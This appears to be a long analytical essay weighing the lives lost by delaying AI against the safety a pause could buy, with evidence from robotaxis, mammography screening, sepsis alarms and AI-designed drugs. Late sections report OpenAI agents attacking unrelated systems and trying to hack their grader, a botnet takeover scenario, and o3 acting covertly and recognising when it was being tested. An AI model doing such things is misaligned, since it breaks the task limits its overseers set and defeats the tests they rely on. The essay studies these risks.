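The last row is an extreme upper limit. It assumes a fleet 25 times the present size, running 2026 software, from the first day of 2018, which no law could have achieved. Even that fleet would have prevented about 0.13 percent of the deaths, or one in 770. If the cars had prevented every death instead of 80 percent, the limit would rise only to about 450 lives.

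### Delay from law and delay from technology

Waymo opened its service in Phoenix in 2020, and nothing in Arizona law kept it from adding cars. It still grew slowly, most likely because the cars were expensive and the company needed time to make them safe and to check that they were. By June 2026 it had driven 92 million miles in the area, enough to save about one life over those six years.

Waymo has also grown quickly since then without help from Congress. Its cars drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, twice as many as from 2021 through 2024. In August it opened its services in Dallas and Houston to everyone. This growth suggests that the lack of a federal law was not the main obstacle.

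In the simplified version of RAND's early-sale scenario, cars 10 percent safer than the average driver would have gone on sale in 2020, driven about 800 billion miles by the end of 2024 and saved about 2,500 lives. But no carmaker had such a car to sell. People could buy only driver assistance, such as General Motors' Super Cruise. Nearly all of those 2,500 lives were therefore lost because the technology wasn't ready, and no vote in Congress could have saved them.

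Frazier and Thierer could answer that the law affects how fast the technology develops. A clear federal framework might have attracted more investment, kept weaker companies in business and put more cars on the road to learn from. This is the best argument that the bills mattered, and it's why the table allows for a setback of a year or two, though nobody has shown that there was one. They write that there was already "clear evidence" in 2017 that the cars were safer than the average driver, but the record of driverless operation that now supports that claim began years later.

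If the bills' failure did set the industry back, most of the resulting deaths are still to come. If robotaxis eventually do a tenth of American driving and are 80 percent safer than human drivers, they would save about 2,930 lives a year at the 2025 death rate. A lasting one-year setback would delay every stage of their growth by a year, so the total loss would equal one year of that final benefit. Hardly any of those deaths would have occurred before 2025. The loss would be smaller if the industry caught up, or if other measures made human driving safer in the meantime.

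## How fast AI turns into lives saved in medicine

Self-driving cars saved few lives in their early years because there were so few of them. The largest claims about delay concern medicine, where new capabilities also take time to reach people. The record of AI tools in hospitals, and of drugs that AI helped to design, suggests that the share of deaths AI can avert is at first far below the 100 percent that Barnett assumes.

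### Breast screening in Sweden

The best evidence comes from MASAI, a randomised trial that assigned 105,934 Swedish women to one of two ways of reading their mammograms (breast X-rays). In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in Europe. In the other group, an AI system first scored the images for risk. One radiologist then read the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones, with the AI marking suspicious areas. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, followed the women for two years to count interval cancers, which surface after a clear screening and before the next one. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) gives the counts:

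| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| All cancers found | 420 | 355 |

False alarms were about equally common in the two groups, and AI cut the radiologists' reading work by 44 percent. The increase in cancers found at screening is well established. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, puts it at 29 percent, with a margin of error from 9 to 51 percent.

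The fall in interval cancers is much less certain. ecancer reports a 12 percent reduction, but the results are compatible with anything from a 35 percent fall to an 18 percent rise. The trial was designed to show only that AI-supported screening was not more than 20 percent worse on this measure, and it narrowly did so.

Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, yet doctors found 65 more in the AI group. Per 100,000 women, screening with AI support found 142 more cancers, but only 21 fewer surfaced over the next two years. So most of the extra cancers would probably not have surfaced in that time. Some would have become dangerous later, so finding them early may save lives, while others might never have caused harm. MASAI did not measure deaths from breast cancer, so it can't show how many there were of each.

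### A year's delay for 100,000 women

To estimate the deaths from a year's delay, we can assume that 100,000 women each attend one screening that year, AI would have worked as well as it did in the MASAI trial, and every clinic would have used it from the first day. Without AI, two radiologists would read each mammogram. We also need to know how much a woman's chance of survival improves when screening finds her cancer.

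*Long-term survival of interval breast cancers in breast cancer screening in Wales* (Fong, Evans and colleagues, 2012) found that 81.6 percent of women whose cancers were detected at screening were still alive after at least ten years, compared with 72.4 percent of women with interval cancers. If earlier detection would have given the 21 women with avoidable interval cancers the higher survival rate, the delay leads to about two deaths (21 × 0.092).

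That may be too many, because interval cancers often grow faster and may kill even when doctors find them early. *Incidence, Characteristics, and Outcomes of Interval Breast Cancers* (Niraula, Biswanger and colleagues, 2020) found that interval cancers in Manitoba were six times as likely to be high-grade as cancers found by screening, and carried 3.5 times the risk of death from breast cancer. But *Risk Factors and Mortality Among Women With Interval Breast Cancer* (Song, Tran and colleagues, 2024) found similar overall mortality for the two kinds of cancer in Korea, which would suggest that the delay causes no deaths.

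Two deaths may also be an underestimate, because the figure ignores the other cancers that AI found early. Hill and Roadevin (2026), in *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection*, simulated the British screening programme using data from a different Swedish trial, in which AI replaced one of the two radiologists. In the simulation, of 100,000 women invited from the age of 50, 1,545 eventually died of breast cancer with standard reading and 1,506 with AI. The 39 lives saved come to 5.6 per round if spread evenly over seven rounds of screening. Since about 78 percent of invitations lead to a mammogram, that is about seven lives per 100,000 women screened.

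| Assumption | Deaths from a year's delay, per 100,000 women screened |
|---|---|
| Earlier detection does not improve survival | 0 |
| The 21 avoided interval cancers gain the Welsh difference in survival | 2 |
| The British simulation is right | 7 |
| All 142 extra cancers gain the Welsh difference in survival | 13 |

The British programme performs 1.95 million mammograms a year. At two deaths per 100,000 mammograms, each year of delay would mean about 40 deaths, and at seven it would mean about 140. Most of these women would die years after the delay ended.

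Estimates of the healthy life gained differ even more. Hill and Roadevin's model gives 19 extra quality-adjusted life-years (years of life with a deduction for ill health) per 100,000 women over a lifetime of screening, with later years discounted. In *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis*, Lyth, Gialias and colleagues (2025) estimated 10.8 per 1,000 women, or 1,080 per 100,000. Women in the Swedish model have more than twice as many screenings, but this explains only part of the difference. The Swedish model also assumes that each extra cancer found at screening means one fewer interval cancer, whereas in MASAI there was one fewer for every seven extra cancers found.

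In the British simulation, AI prevents 2.5 percent of breast cancer deaths. The prevented deaths equal 0.04 percent of deaths from all causes, because the simulation includes every woman's eventual death.

### A sepsis alarm that missed most cases

Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, is a leading cause of death in American hospitals. In 2018 Epic, the largest supplier of hospital record systems in the United States, released a model to predict it. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model before anyone independent had tested it. According to Sánchez, when researchers eventually checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88 percent of its alerts were false. Doctors had not noticed, because they saw the alerts one patient at a time.

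If a regulator had held this model back until outsiders had tested it, the delay would have harmed few patients. An estimate of the deaths from that delay based on Epic's own tests would have been far too high.

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. Depending on the health system, the new version scored a patient who developed sepsis above one who didn't in 82 to 92 percent of comparisons, and the old version did so in 65 to 84 percent. Random guessing would do so in 50 percent. At a setting that caught 60 percent of cases, the new version still gave three to seven false alarms for every correct one.

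The new model is clearly better, but Wong and colleagues measured its accuracy, not whether fewer patients died. In August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the old version. According to TechTarget, researchers at Northwell Health reviewed 22 outside tests of Epic's prediction tools and knew of no earlier systematic evaluation of how the tools perform in practice.

### When accurate software doesn't help

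Even very accurate software saves nobody if doctors don't act on it. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. Those who could consult GPT-4 scored 76 percent, those who couldn't scored 74 percent, and GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. GPT-4 is now several generations out of date, but a more accurate model might not have helped these physicians much more, since they already had access to better answers than their own.

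Software can also make doctors worse. In one experiment, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The most experienced readers rated only 46 percent of the images correctly when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 82 percent when it was right. The experimenters deliberately gave wrong suggestions far more often than real systems do, so we can't use the result to estimate how many patients such errors harm. Polish clinics began routinely using AI in colonoscopies to help doctors spot growths that can turn into cancer. Over the next three months, the doctors' detection rate in examinations without AI fell from 28 to 22 percent, though other changes in the clinics could explain this.

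Letting AI decide alone would avoid relying on doctors who ignore or misuse it, and may soon be the best choice for some tasks. But in Hill and Roadevin's simulation, AI alone prevented only ten deaths per 100,000 women, compared with 39 for AI with one radiologist.

### Does the FDA hold back clinical AI?

The complaint that American regulators delay medical AI closely resembles the older one about the drug lag. *The FDA's AI Double-Talk*, by the physicians Dreyer and Hillis in RealClearHealth, cites a review that found 97 percent of AI devices for eye care available in the European Union but only 8 percent in the United States. The FDA had authorised one of the 26 AI devices for digital pathology on sale in Europe and Britain. A skin cancer detector reached Europe and Australia three years before the United States. Harrison.ai's software can look for 124 findings on a chest X-ray abroad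 but only five in the United States, and the FDA rejected the company's petition for an alternative route to approval. Dreyer and Hillis disclose that they know the company through board service and joint research.

These figures show a real lag, but they count devices, not patients helped. Wardell and Lasagna addressed the same problem with drugs by estimating how many deaths a safer sleeping pill would have prevented. Dreyer and Hillis offer no such estimate. The two tools with the most evidence about their performance don't support the complaint either. According to Lyth and colleagues, the FDA has cleared the AI system that MASAI tested, and Epic's first sepsis model spread through American hospitals without independent testing.

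The FDA has also loosened some of its rules. American law exempts software from device regulation if it only advises a clinician who can independently review the reasons for its advice. In January 2026 the agency said it would generally not enforce its device rules against such software for giving a single recommendation, as long as only one option is "clinically appropriate". Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) notes that the FDA did not define the phrase. The agency still oversees software that replaces a clinician's judgement or affects urgent care, according to Orrick's *FDA Eases Oversight for AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearables* (2026). That seems to include sepsis alarms.

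Chatbots and other generative AI are harder to fit into these rules because they can produce so many different outputs. In August the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use them. The paper drew hundreds of comments, according to Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, supports judging a device by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, 2026). It warns that a framework that is too strict or too lax could delay patients' access. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, wants Congress to create separate rules for models that academic medical centres build and use themselves, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*.

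Defenders of stricter testing can reply that many AI tools reach hospitals without any trial of whether they help patients live longer, so patients lose no measured benefit when a regulator delays one. Sánchez's review partly supports them, since it found good trials showing that AI helps doctors detect more, but few that followed patients long enough to see whether the extra detection helped them.

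But a benefit can exist before anyone measures it. As with an untested drug, the chance that a tool does nothing lowers the expected loss from delaying it, but not to zero. A trial could show whether the tool works, and might take less time than the debate over the rules.

### Drugs that AI helps to design

AI can also save lives by finding new drugs. One of the best-known examples is rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, an incurable scarring of the lungs. The company used AI to choose both the protein to target and the molecule to use against it. In a trial that *Nature Medicine* published in June 2025, 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. By the end, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on the placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. This is encouraging,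 but only 18 patients took the highest dose, and 12 weeks is too short to show whether the drug helps people live longer.

Insilico took about 18 months to go from a target to a candidate drug, and roughly another year to begin testing it on volunteers in early 2022. It began treating patients in the second-stage trial in mid-2023 and announced the results in November 2024. By then, human testing had taken longer than all the work before it, and the drug still needed a larger trial.

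Another drug, a psoriasis pill called zasocitinib, has gone further. Its designers relied heavily on computer simulation, and in December 2025 Takeda reported success in two late-stage trials that had begun about two years earlier. The pill may help many people, but it will save few lives because psoriasis seldom kills.

AI has so far mostly shortened the stages before human trials. Zecola notes in *Will HHS Enhance or Stall the Promise of Artificial Intelligence for Healthcare?* that the FDA requires the same three phases of trials for AI-discovered drugs as for any others. In January 2025, the agency introduced a seven-step framework for companies that use AI to produce evidence for their applications. Zecola, a former technology executive who has lived with Parkinson's disease for more than two decades, believes that regulation slows medicine more than biology does. He wants the FDA to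 start again with only the requirements it needs to establish safety and effectiveness.

Zecola's main example is gene editing. Scientists finished mapping the human genome in 2003, and the first treatment to use the gene-editing tool CRISPR won approval in 2023. For the first nine of those twenty years, scientists had not yet shown that CRISPR could edit DNA, so the FDA had no CRISPR treatment to delay. The FDA may have added to the other eleven years, but Zecola does not separate its review time from the time that research and trials would have taken anyway.

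### From a cure to fewer deaths

Dario Amodei is much more optimistic about the pace. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. He has a personal reason to want speed, since his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. But in the same essay he asks companies to slow the growth of AI capabilities, so he evidently doesn't think the deaths from a modest delay are a decisive reason against it.

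His forecast could come true without a large fall in deaths over the same period, partly because some trials must run until enough patients have died to show whether a treatment works. Suppose a drug halves the death rate, and a trial gives it to 1,000 people and a placebo to another 1,000. If 5 percent of untreated patients die each year, about 50 people in the placebo group and 25 in the drug group will die within a year, which is strong evidence that the drug works. If only 1 percent die each year, roughly the rate for Americans around 60, getting the same evidence takes five years or five times as many people. A treatment for ageing would face this problem if regulators wanted proof that it prevents deaths.

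Trials can be somewhat shorter if they enrol more patients, and AI may shorten them further by finding drugs with bigger effects or early signs that reliably predict survival. Companies designed Covid vaccines, tested them and got the first authorisations within a year, but the trials produced clear results within months because infections were so common in 2020. Harms that take years to develop, like practolol's, are harder to rule out quickly.

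Some treatments are also hard to make. The manufacturer of Casgevy, the gene-editing treatment approved in 2023, makes each dose from the patient's own cells, and the treatment's American list price is $2.2 million. If an AI discovered a hundred such treatments, delivering them would still take factories, specialist hospitals and money. Pills are far cheaper to produce, but even they don't reach everyone who needs them. Doctors have been able to cure tuberculosis with antibiotics since the 1950s, but it still kills more than a million people a year.

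Bostrom expects the same limits to keep systems just short of AGI from quickly reducing deaths. He adds that if death rates change sharply around that time, a rise is more likely than a fall, because such systems could help people make biological weapons or set off a major war. His doubts are about near-AGI systems, and a superintelligence might do much better. It could presumably plan trials and run factories better than people, but it would still have to wait to see whether patients survived.

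### How large is the avertable share?

For a rough estimate, suppose AI discovers a set of cures all at once, they work perfectly, and after the trials their use rises in a straight line until 80 percent of patients receive them. The inputs are guesses, chosen to cover a wide range. The last three columns give the share of all deaths that the cures prevent.

| Case | Deaths from diseases AI can cure | Length of trials | Time to reach 80% of patients | First 5 years | First 10 years | Eventually |
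|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 20% | 8 years | 15 years | 0 | 0.2% | 16% |
| Middle | 60% | 6 years | 10 years | 0 | 4% | 48% |
| Fast | 60% | 3 years | 5 years | 4% | 22% | 48% |

The middle and fast cases involve the same cures, but the fast case prevents more than five times as many deaths in the first ten years. Over that period, the speed of trials and distribution matters as much as what AI can discover.

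These early shares understate the harm from a delay that sets everything back permanently. As with robotaxis, a permanent one-year setback means losing a year of the eventual benefit, which in the middle case is 48 percent of one year's deaths. Most of those deaths would come more than a decade after the delay. The loss would be smaller if the delayed cures spread faster, for example because governments had used the time to prepare for large trials. Barnett's 100 percent is too high even for a permanent setback, but it is closer to the eventual share than to the early one.

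Software that helps doctors could save lives sooner than new drugs, because hospitals can install it in months. Sánchez cites an estimate that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable 795,000 Americans a year. Slightly under half of them die, and these deaths make up about 12 percent of all American deaths. If AI prevented a tenth of them within a few years, it would avert about 1.2 percent of all American deaths. That would be a great achievement compared with AI-supported breast screening, which prevents about 0.04 percent of women's deaths in the British simulation.

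Adding the 1.2 percent to the fast case for new cures gives a high end of about 5 percent of all deaths prevented over the first five years. At the low end, no cures arrive in that time and a few tools like the one in MASAI prevent perhaps 0.1 percent. With 62 million deaths a year worldwide, that is about 60,000 to 3 million lives saved a year.

The upper figure is 50 times the lower one, and the true share could lie outside that range. MASAI, the strongest trial supporting the range, did not measure deaths. The figures for new cures depend on treatments that nobody has discovered yet.

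## What waiting buys

If AI would at first save between 60,000 and 3 million lives a year, anyone who delays it needs to show that the delay is worth that many lives. During the delay, researchers might learn whether the technology is dangerous or make it less dangerous. If they do neither, the launch is as risky as before, and people have died during the delay without any benefit to others.

### Keeping the choice open

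Option value is what someone gains by postponing an irreversible choice until they know more. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked it out in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), which considers whether to develop a natural area that nobody could restore afterwards. People who preserve the area can still change their minds when they know more about what it is worth. Development should therefore have to pass a stricter test than an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits, even if the person deciding doesn't mind risk.

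Suppose a new technology has an 80 percent chance of being safe. If it is safe, it saves 1,000 lives in each of two periods. If it isn't, it kills 6,000 people, and nobody can stop it once it is in use. Launching it now saves 400 lives on average (0.8 × 2,000 − 0.2 × 6,000), so it passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. But if one period of study would reveal whether it is safe, waiting saves 800 lives on average (0.8 × 1,000), because nobody would then launch the dangerous version. The option value of waiting is the difference, 400 lives.

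The answer changes if study reveals nothing, or if people can withdraw a dangerous technology after it has killed 1,000:

| How people discover the danger | Can they withdraw it? | Lives saved by launching now | Lives saved by waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| By studying it | No | 400 | 800 |
| Only by using it | No | 400 | 0 |
| By studying it | Yes | 1,400 | 800 |
| Only by using it | Yes | 1,400 | 600 |

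Waiting is better only in the top row. In the row below it, waiting saves nobody, because one period of benefits is too little to justify the risk, so the technology never gets launched. The study in the top row has to be fairly good, though not perfect. If it caught a dangerous technology only two times in three, waiting would save 400 lives, the same as launching now.

Economists who model the adoption of AI disagree for much the same reason. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model a technology that raises productivity in many industries but may cause a disaster. Society learns about the danger over time, however much it uses the technology, so the best policy is to adopt it slowly at first and faster later. If the possible damage grows with the technology's productivity, a more productive technology should spread more slowly. In *How Learning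 About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), Joshua Gans assumes instead that regulators learn about harms by watching people use AI. Faster adoption is then generally better because it reveals the harms sooner, and the case for it is stronger if adoption can be reversed.

Both assumptions hold for some AI systems but not others. A hospital can find out whether a sepsis alarm works by using it, and can switch it off if it doesn't. But nobody wants to launch a superintelligence to find out whether it would seize control. Irving's worry that the basic disagreements about AI safety will stay open too long supports a pause only if more time would settle them without a launch.

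AI development may pass through a stage when systems are capable enough to be worth studying but not yet able to do irreparable damage. Dario Amodei thinks the industry has reached that stage.

### Amodei's case for pacing

Proposals to slow AI are several years old. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* argued that people worried about AI tended to dismiss the idea without much thought, and in March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking companies to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. Amodei writes in his September 2026 essay that such a pause "made little sense" at the time, because nobody could say what to do with the extra months. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world and weren't capable of much deception or hacking, so looking for those dangers in them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting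 on bacteria.

He says today's models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers spent it on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend).

Two developments persuaded Amodei. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded their work. Nobody was hurt, but he fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm, just as badly aligned, could take over the entire internet with a lasting botnet (a network of hijacked computers)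 and might do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

The incident supports Amodei's point about learning, since no model from 2023 could have behaved that way. His argument is less convincing as a guide to when to slow down. Next year's models will be more informative than this year's, so someone in 2027 could use the same argument to say that slowing down in 2026 had made little sense. Deciding when to slow down requires an estimate of how close the danger is, and experts' estimates differ widely. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance that before 2029 an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert at over 50 percent. Ege Erdil put it at about 20 percent, and his median date for full automation is 2040. If Erdil is right, researchers in the 2030s may think of today's models much as Amodei thinks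 of those from 2023.

He also mentions that slowing down gives the public more time to deliberate. Deliberation doesn't require capable models to study, so slowing down in 2023 would have had this benefit too.

Amodei proposes three steps, none of which stops training altogether:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as the testing organisation METR, the kind of access an employee has. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments and report incidents, as banking supervisors sometimes do from inside banks. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
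2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

The evaluators matter for the other two steps, because a company has little reason to slow down if it can't tell whether its rivals are slowing down too.

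### Who agreed

The essay appeared on a Saturday. Parekh (2026) reports in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed with it by that night. Microsoft's Satya Nadella was also in favour. Two days earlier, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI companies train on, had opposed slowing down. Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that the call was gaining traction. A lull had begun before the call, without a formal agreement. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) compared the situation in August to a motor race under a caution flag.

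AI companies have to keep paying for new rounds of research while building data centres for fast-growing demand, and Hsiao (2026), in *AI slowdown calls expose the financial strain of the frontier race*, points out that a coordinated slowdown could give them some financial relief. But Hsiao found that public evidence does not establish this as their motive for calling for one. Agreeing in public was easy for these companies because it bound none of them. Their agreement shows that they are worried, or want to seem so, but it is little evidence of how much safer a year's delay would make anyone.

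### Fourteen days

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) calls for a law that requires risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier in general. He still considers stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that authoritarian states must not build it first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely.

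Anthropic also adopted its own speed limit. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making later models more capable. It is delaying the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, notes that Amodei proposes that the law require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days.

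Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is almost at a loss for words over the 14 days. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He now thinks that slowing to 85 would be a more accurate comparison, and that the driver should stop.

Häggström supposes that, once self-improvement takes off, six more generations of Anthropic's models will bring AI to the level that worries him. Under Anthropic's voluntary rule, six waits of 14 days would add up to 84 days. Under the proposed law, six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to between 12 and 18 months, which is roughly the "year or two" that Amodei says would greatly reduce the risk. Even the law might gain less time than this, because researchers could keep using the previous model during each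 wait.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that states should remain free to pass stricter laws and that obeying a safety law shouldn't protect a company from being sued. But Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's standard of safety "woefully inadequate", and doubts that persuading other companies to copy that standard justifies racing to build superintelligence.

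Others want a complete halt. Constantin (2026) reports in *DealBook AGI panel* that Dan Hendrycks called in November for a pause in frontier training. Max Hodak, on the same panel, replied that a ban on training would require "an exhaustive surveillance state". Whether it would depends on what the ban covers. Inspectors can find a data centre that draws as much power as a city, but stopping people from thinking up better algorithms would take far more intrusive methods.

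### When restraint helps and when it backfires

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes here for himself, says people need three abilities to develop AI safely: to make each new level of capability safe, to judge how dangerous the next one is, and to hold back when it is too dangerous. The argument for holding back is that safety work takes time. AI systems can do much of that work, and faster than people can, but how much they achieve still depends on how long they have.

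Carlsmith accuses opponents of restraint of ignoring this. If they admit that humanity might survive only by slowing down, then in that situation "our plan is to die". The accusation is fair against people who would reject restraint even if it worked. But many opponents believe it wouldn't work, and his own essay offers considerable support for that belief.

He is most confident about "building the brakes", his term for gaining the ability to slow down if stronger evidence of danger appears. This is option value again, and it doesn't require anyone to decide now how long a pause should last. Paul Christiano, who runs the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, similarly argues that a short delay now would preserve the ability to delay later. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he says companies should pause work on better algorithms until they can protect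 their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise China could steal a superintelligent system while it was still improving, and the company that built it could no longer risk slowing down, even if it saw its models going wrong.

Restraint is easiest to enforce on computing power, since frontier AI needs huge numbers of chips from a small group of suppliers. Algorithms are much harder to control. Suppose a secret project has 1 percent of the computing power used for today's best model, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to a third each year. The project could match that model in a little over four years. A limit on chips would therefore gain time, but how much would depend on how well governments also slowed research on algorithms.

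An agreement to halt AI development also has to cover how it can resume. Carlsmith distinguishes "red-lighting", which only halts progress, from "green-lighting", which lets it continue once a system is safe enough. Countries that don't trust one another might agree to halt, but to approve a new system together they might have to share details of how it works, which their companies and armed forces would be very reluctant to do.

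He lists several ways restraint could do more harm than good. It could concentrate power in whichever institution controls AI development. Strict but badly designed rules could cause a political backlash without making anyone safer. Unused chips and ideas could pile up during a pause, so that progress came all at once when it ended and society had less time to adapt.

Careful countries could also lose ground to authoritarian ones, and how much this matters depends on how likely a less careful rival is to launch first. Suppose the leading developer could launch now with a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, or pause and reduce it to 10 percent, while a rival's launch during the pause would carry a 40 percent risk. If the rival has a one in three chance of launching first, pausing leaves the overall risk at 20 percent (⅔ × 10 + ⅓ × 40). If that chance is one in ten, pausing lowers the overall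 risk to 13 percent.

Rivalry is therefore a strong argument against a long pause by one company, whose lead Bostrom puts at only a few months. It is a weaker argument against a short pause or one that rivals also observe. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei thinks the United States has other ways to slow China down and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about how soon the danger will come, but they agree that the United States should stop antagonising China if superintelligence will require a treaty.

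### Could a pause become permanent?

Waiting has option value only if people can still launch later. In the LessWrong essay *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that they might not be able to. The essay claims that only two things drive AI progress, Moore's law (the steady improvement of computer chips) and rising investment. Investment depends on momentum and market mood, and wolajacy thinks the reaction to the recent crisis over Jensen Huang shows how easily markets are spooked. wolajacy therefore expects a pause to scare investors away, and writes that it "probably equals an AI winter", a long period with little money or progress. Never building superintelligence would, in wolajacy's view, be worse than running a moderate risk of extinction.

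The worry about investors is reasonable, at least for a complete halt. Investors seem not to mind a mild restriction. Anthropic's share price rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news of its 14-day rule, according to Parekh, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

But a winter need not stop AI permanently. The winters in the 1970s and from the late 1980s both ended. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two years, the same budget buys ten times as much after about seven years, so restarting would keep getting cheaper. A collapse in investment could plausibly delay AI by a decade. Even that would be a large loss on Barnett's figures, because a pause that turned into a ten-year winter would have to lower the probability of catastrophe by 8.3 percentage points to break even.

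Three weeks earlier, Grace had called the fear of a permanent stop "kind of crazy", though she allowed that she might be missing something. She compared the fear to that of a person on fire who doesn't want anyone to put out the flames, in case they can never get warm again. She argued that if AI is as good as its supporters say, people won't forget about it. Yudkowsky, in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, also thinks the choice is between rushing and taking the time to do the job properly, rather than between now and never. He would consider it a great tragedy if humanity never created smarter minds.

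They are probably right that a permanent stop is unlikely, but on a person-affecting view even a small chance of one can outweigh the benefits of a pause. In Bostrom's simplest model, a successful launch gives people 1,400 years on average and no launch gives them 40. A pause that lowers the probability of catastrophe from 25 to 20 percent would raise average life expectancy from 1,050 years to 1,120, leaving aside deaths during the pause. A 6.5 percent chance that the pause never ended would cancel that gain. A ban of sixty or seventy years would have nearly the same effect as a permanent one, because most people now alive would not live to see it end. A ban of that length would hardly matter to someone who cares mainly about later generations.

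Some pauses end within a few years, while others last for decades. In July 1974 a group of leading biologists called for a voluntary halt to some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. Participants at a conference the following February agreed on safeguards under which most of the work could resume. In 2014 the American government stopped funding certain experiments that might make viruses more dangerous, and it started again in 2017. But in 1976 California banned new nuclear power plants until the federal government had approved a way to permanently dispose of their most radioactive waste. The federal government had still not done so by 2025, and the ban remained in force.

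The California law set no end date, and its condition depended on people who had little reason to hurry. A pause until AI is "proven safe" could also last indefinitely, because nobody has agreed on what would count as proof. Christiano's condition, that companies can keep their secrets from being stolen, is easier to check, although a determined government can always ask for better security. Amodei's waiting periods are the least likely to become permanent, since each one expires unless a legislature extends it.

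### How fast does safety work reduce the risk?

The argument for waiting depends on how much safer AI becomes in the meantime, and the available figures are mostly assumptions. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* supposes, for illustration, that the risk falls by 10 percent a year. In Bostrom's schedule, the annual rate of decline starts at 70 percent just after AGI arrives and drops to 2 percent. *Guys I might be an e/acc* uses "rough napkin math" to check the case for a pause, which its writer had mostly accepted. The calculation starts from 60 million deaths a year, a ten-year pause and a 10 percent probability of catastrophe without the pause, but the result depends on the probability with the pause, which is also a guess.

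Experts' judgements are hardly more precise. Christiano expects that fixing the ways models cheat during training, and grading their work better, will help for the next few generations. But he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and he hopes AI systems will find the solution themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, puts the chance of disaster at 50 percent if companies press ahead as fast as they can. He evidently believes that slowing down would lower it, but neither he nor Amodei estimates how much a year of work would reduce the risk.

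In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Apollo Research and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 model to follow rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking an instruction. The share of tests in which it acted covertly fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. If the probability of catastrophe fell that quickly, nobody would need a long pause. But the trained model also recognised more often that it was being tested, which accounts for some of the improvement. And even if a method makes one model act covertly thirty times less often, the danger from the newest models can still grow. The incident with OpenAI's agents took place a year later, when the company had more safety research and much more capable models.

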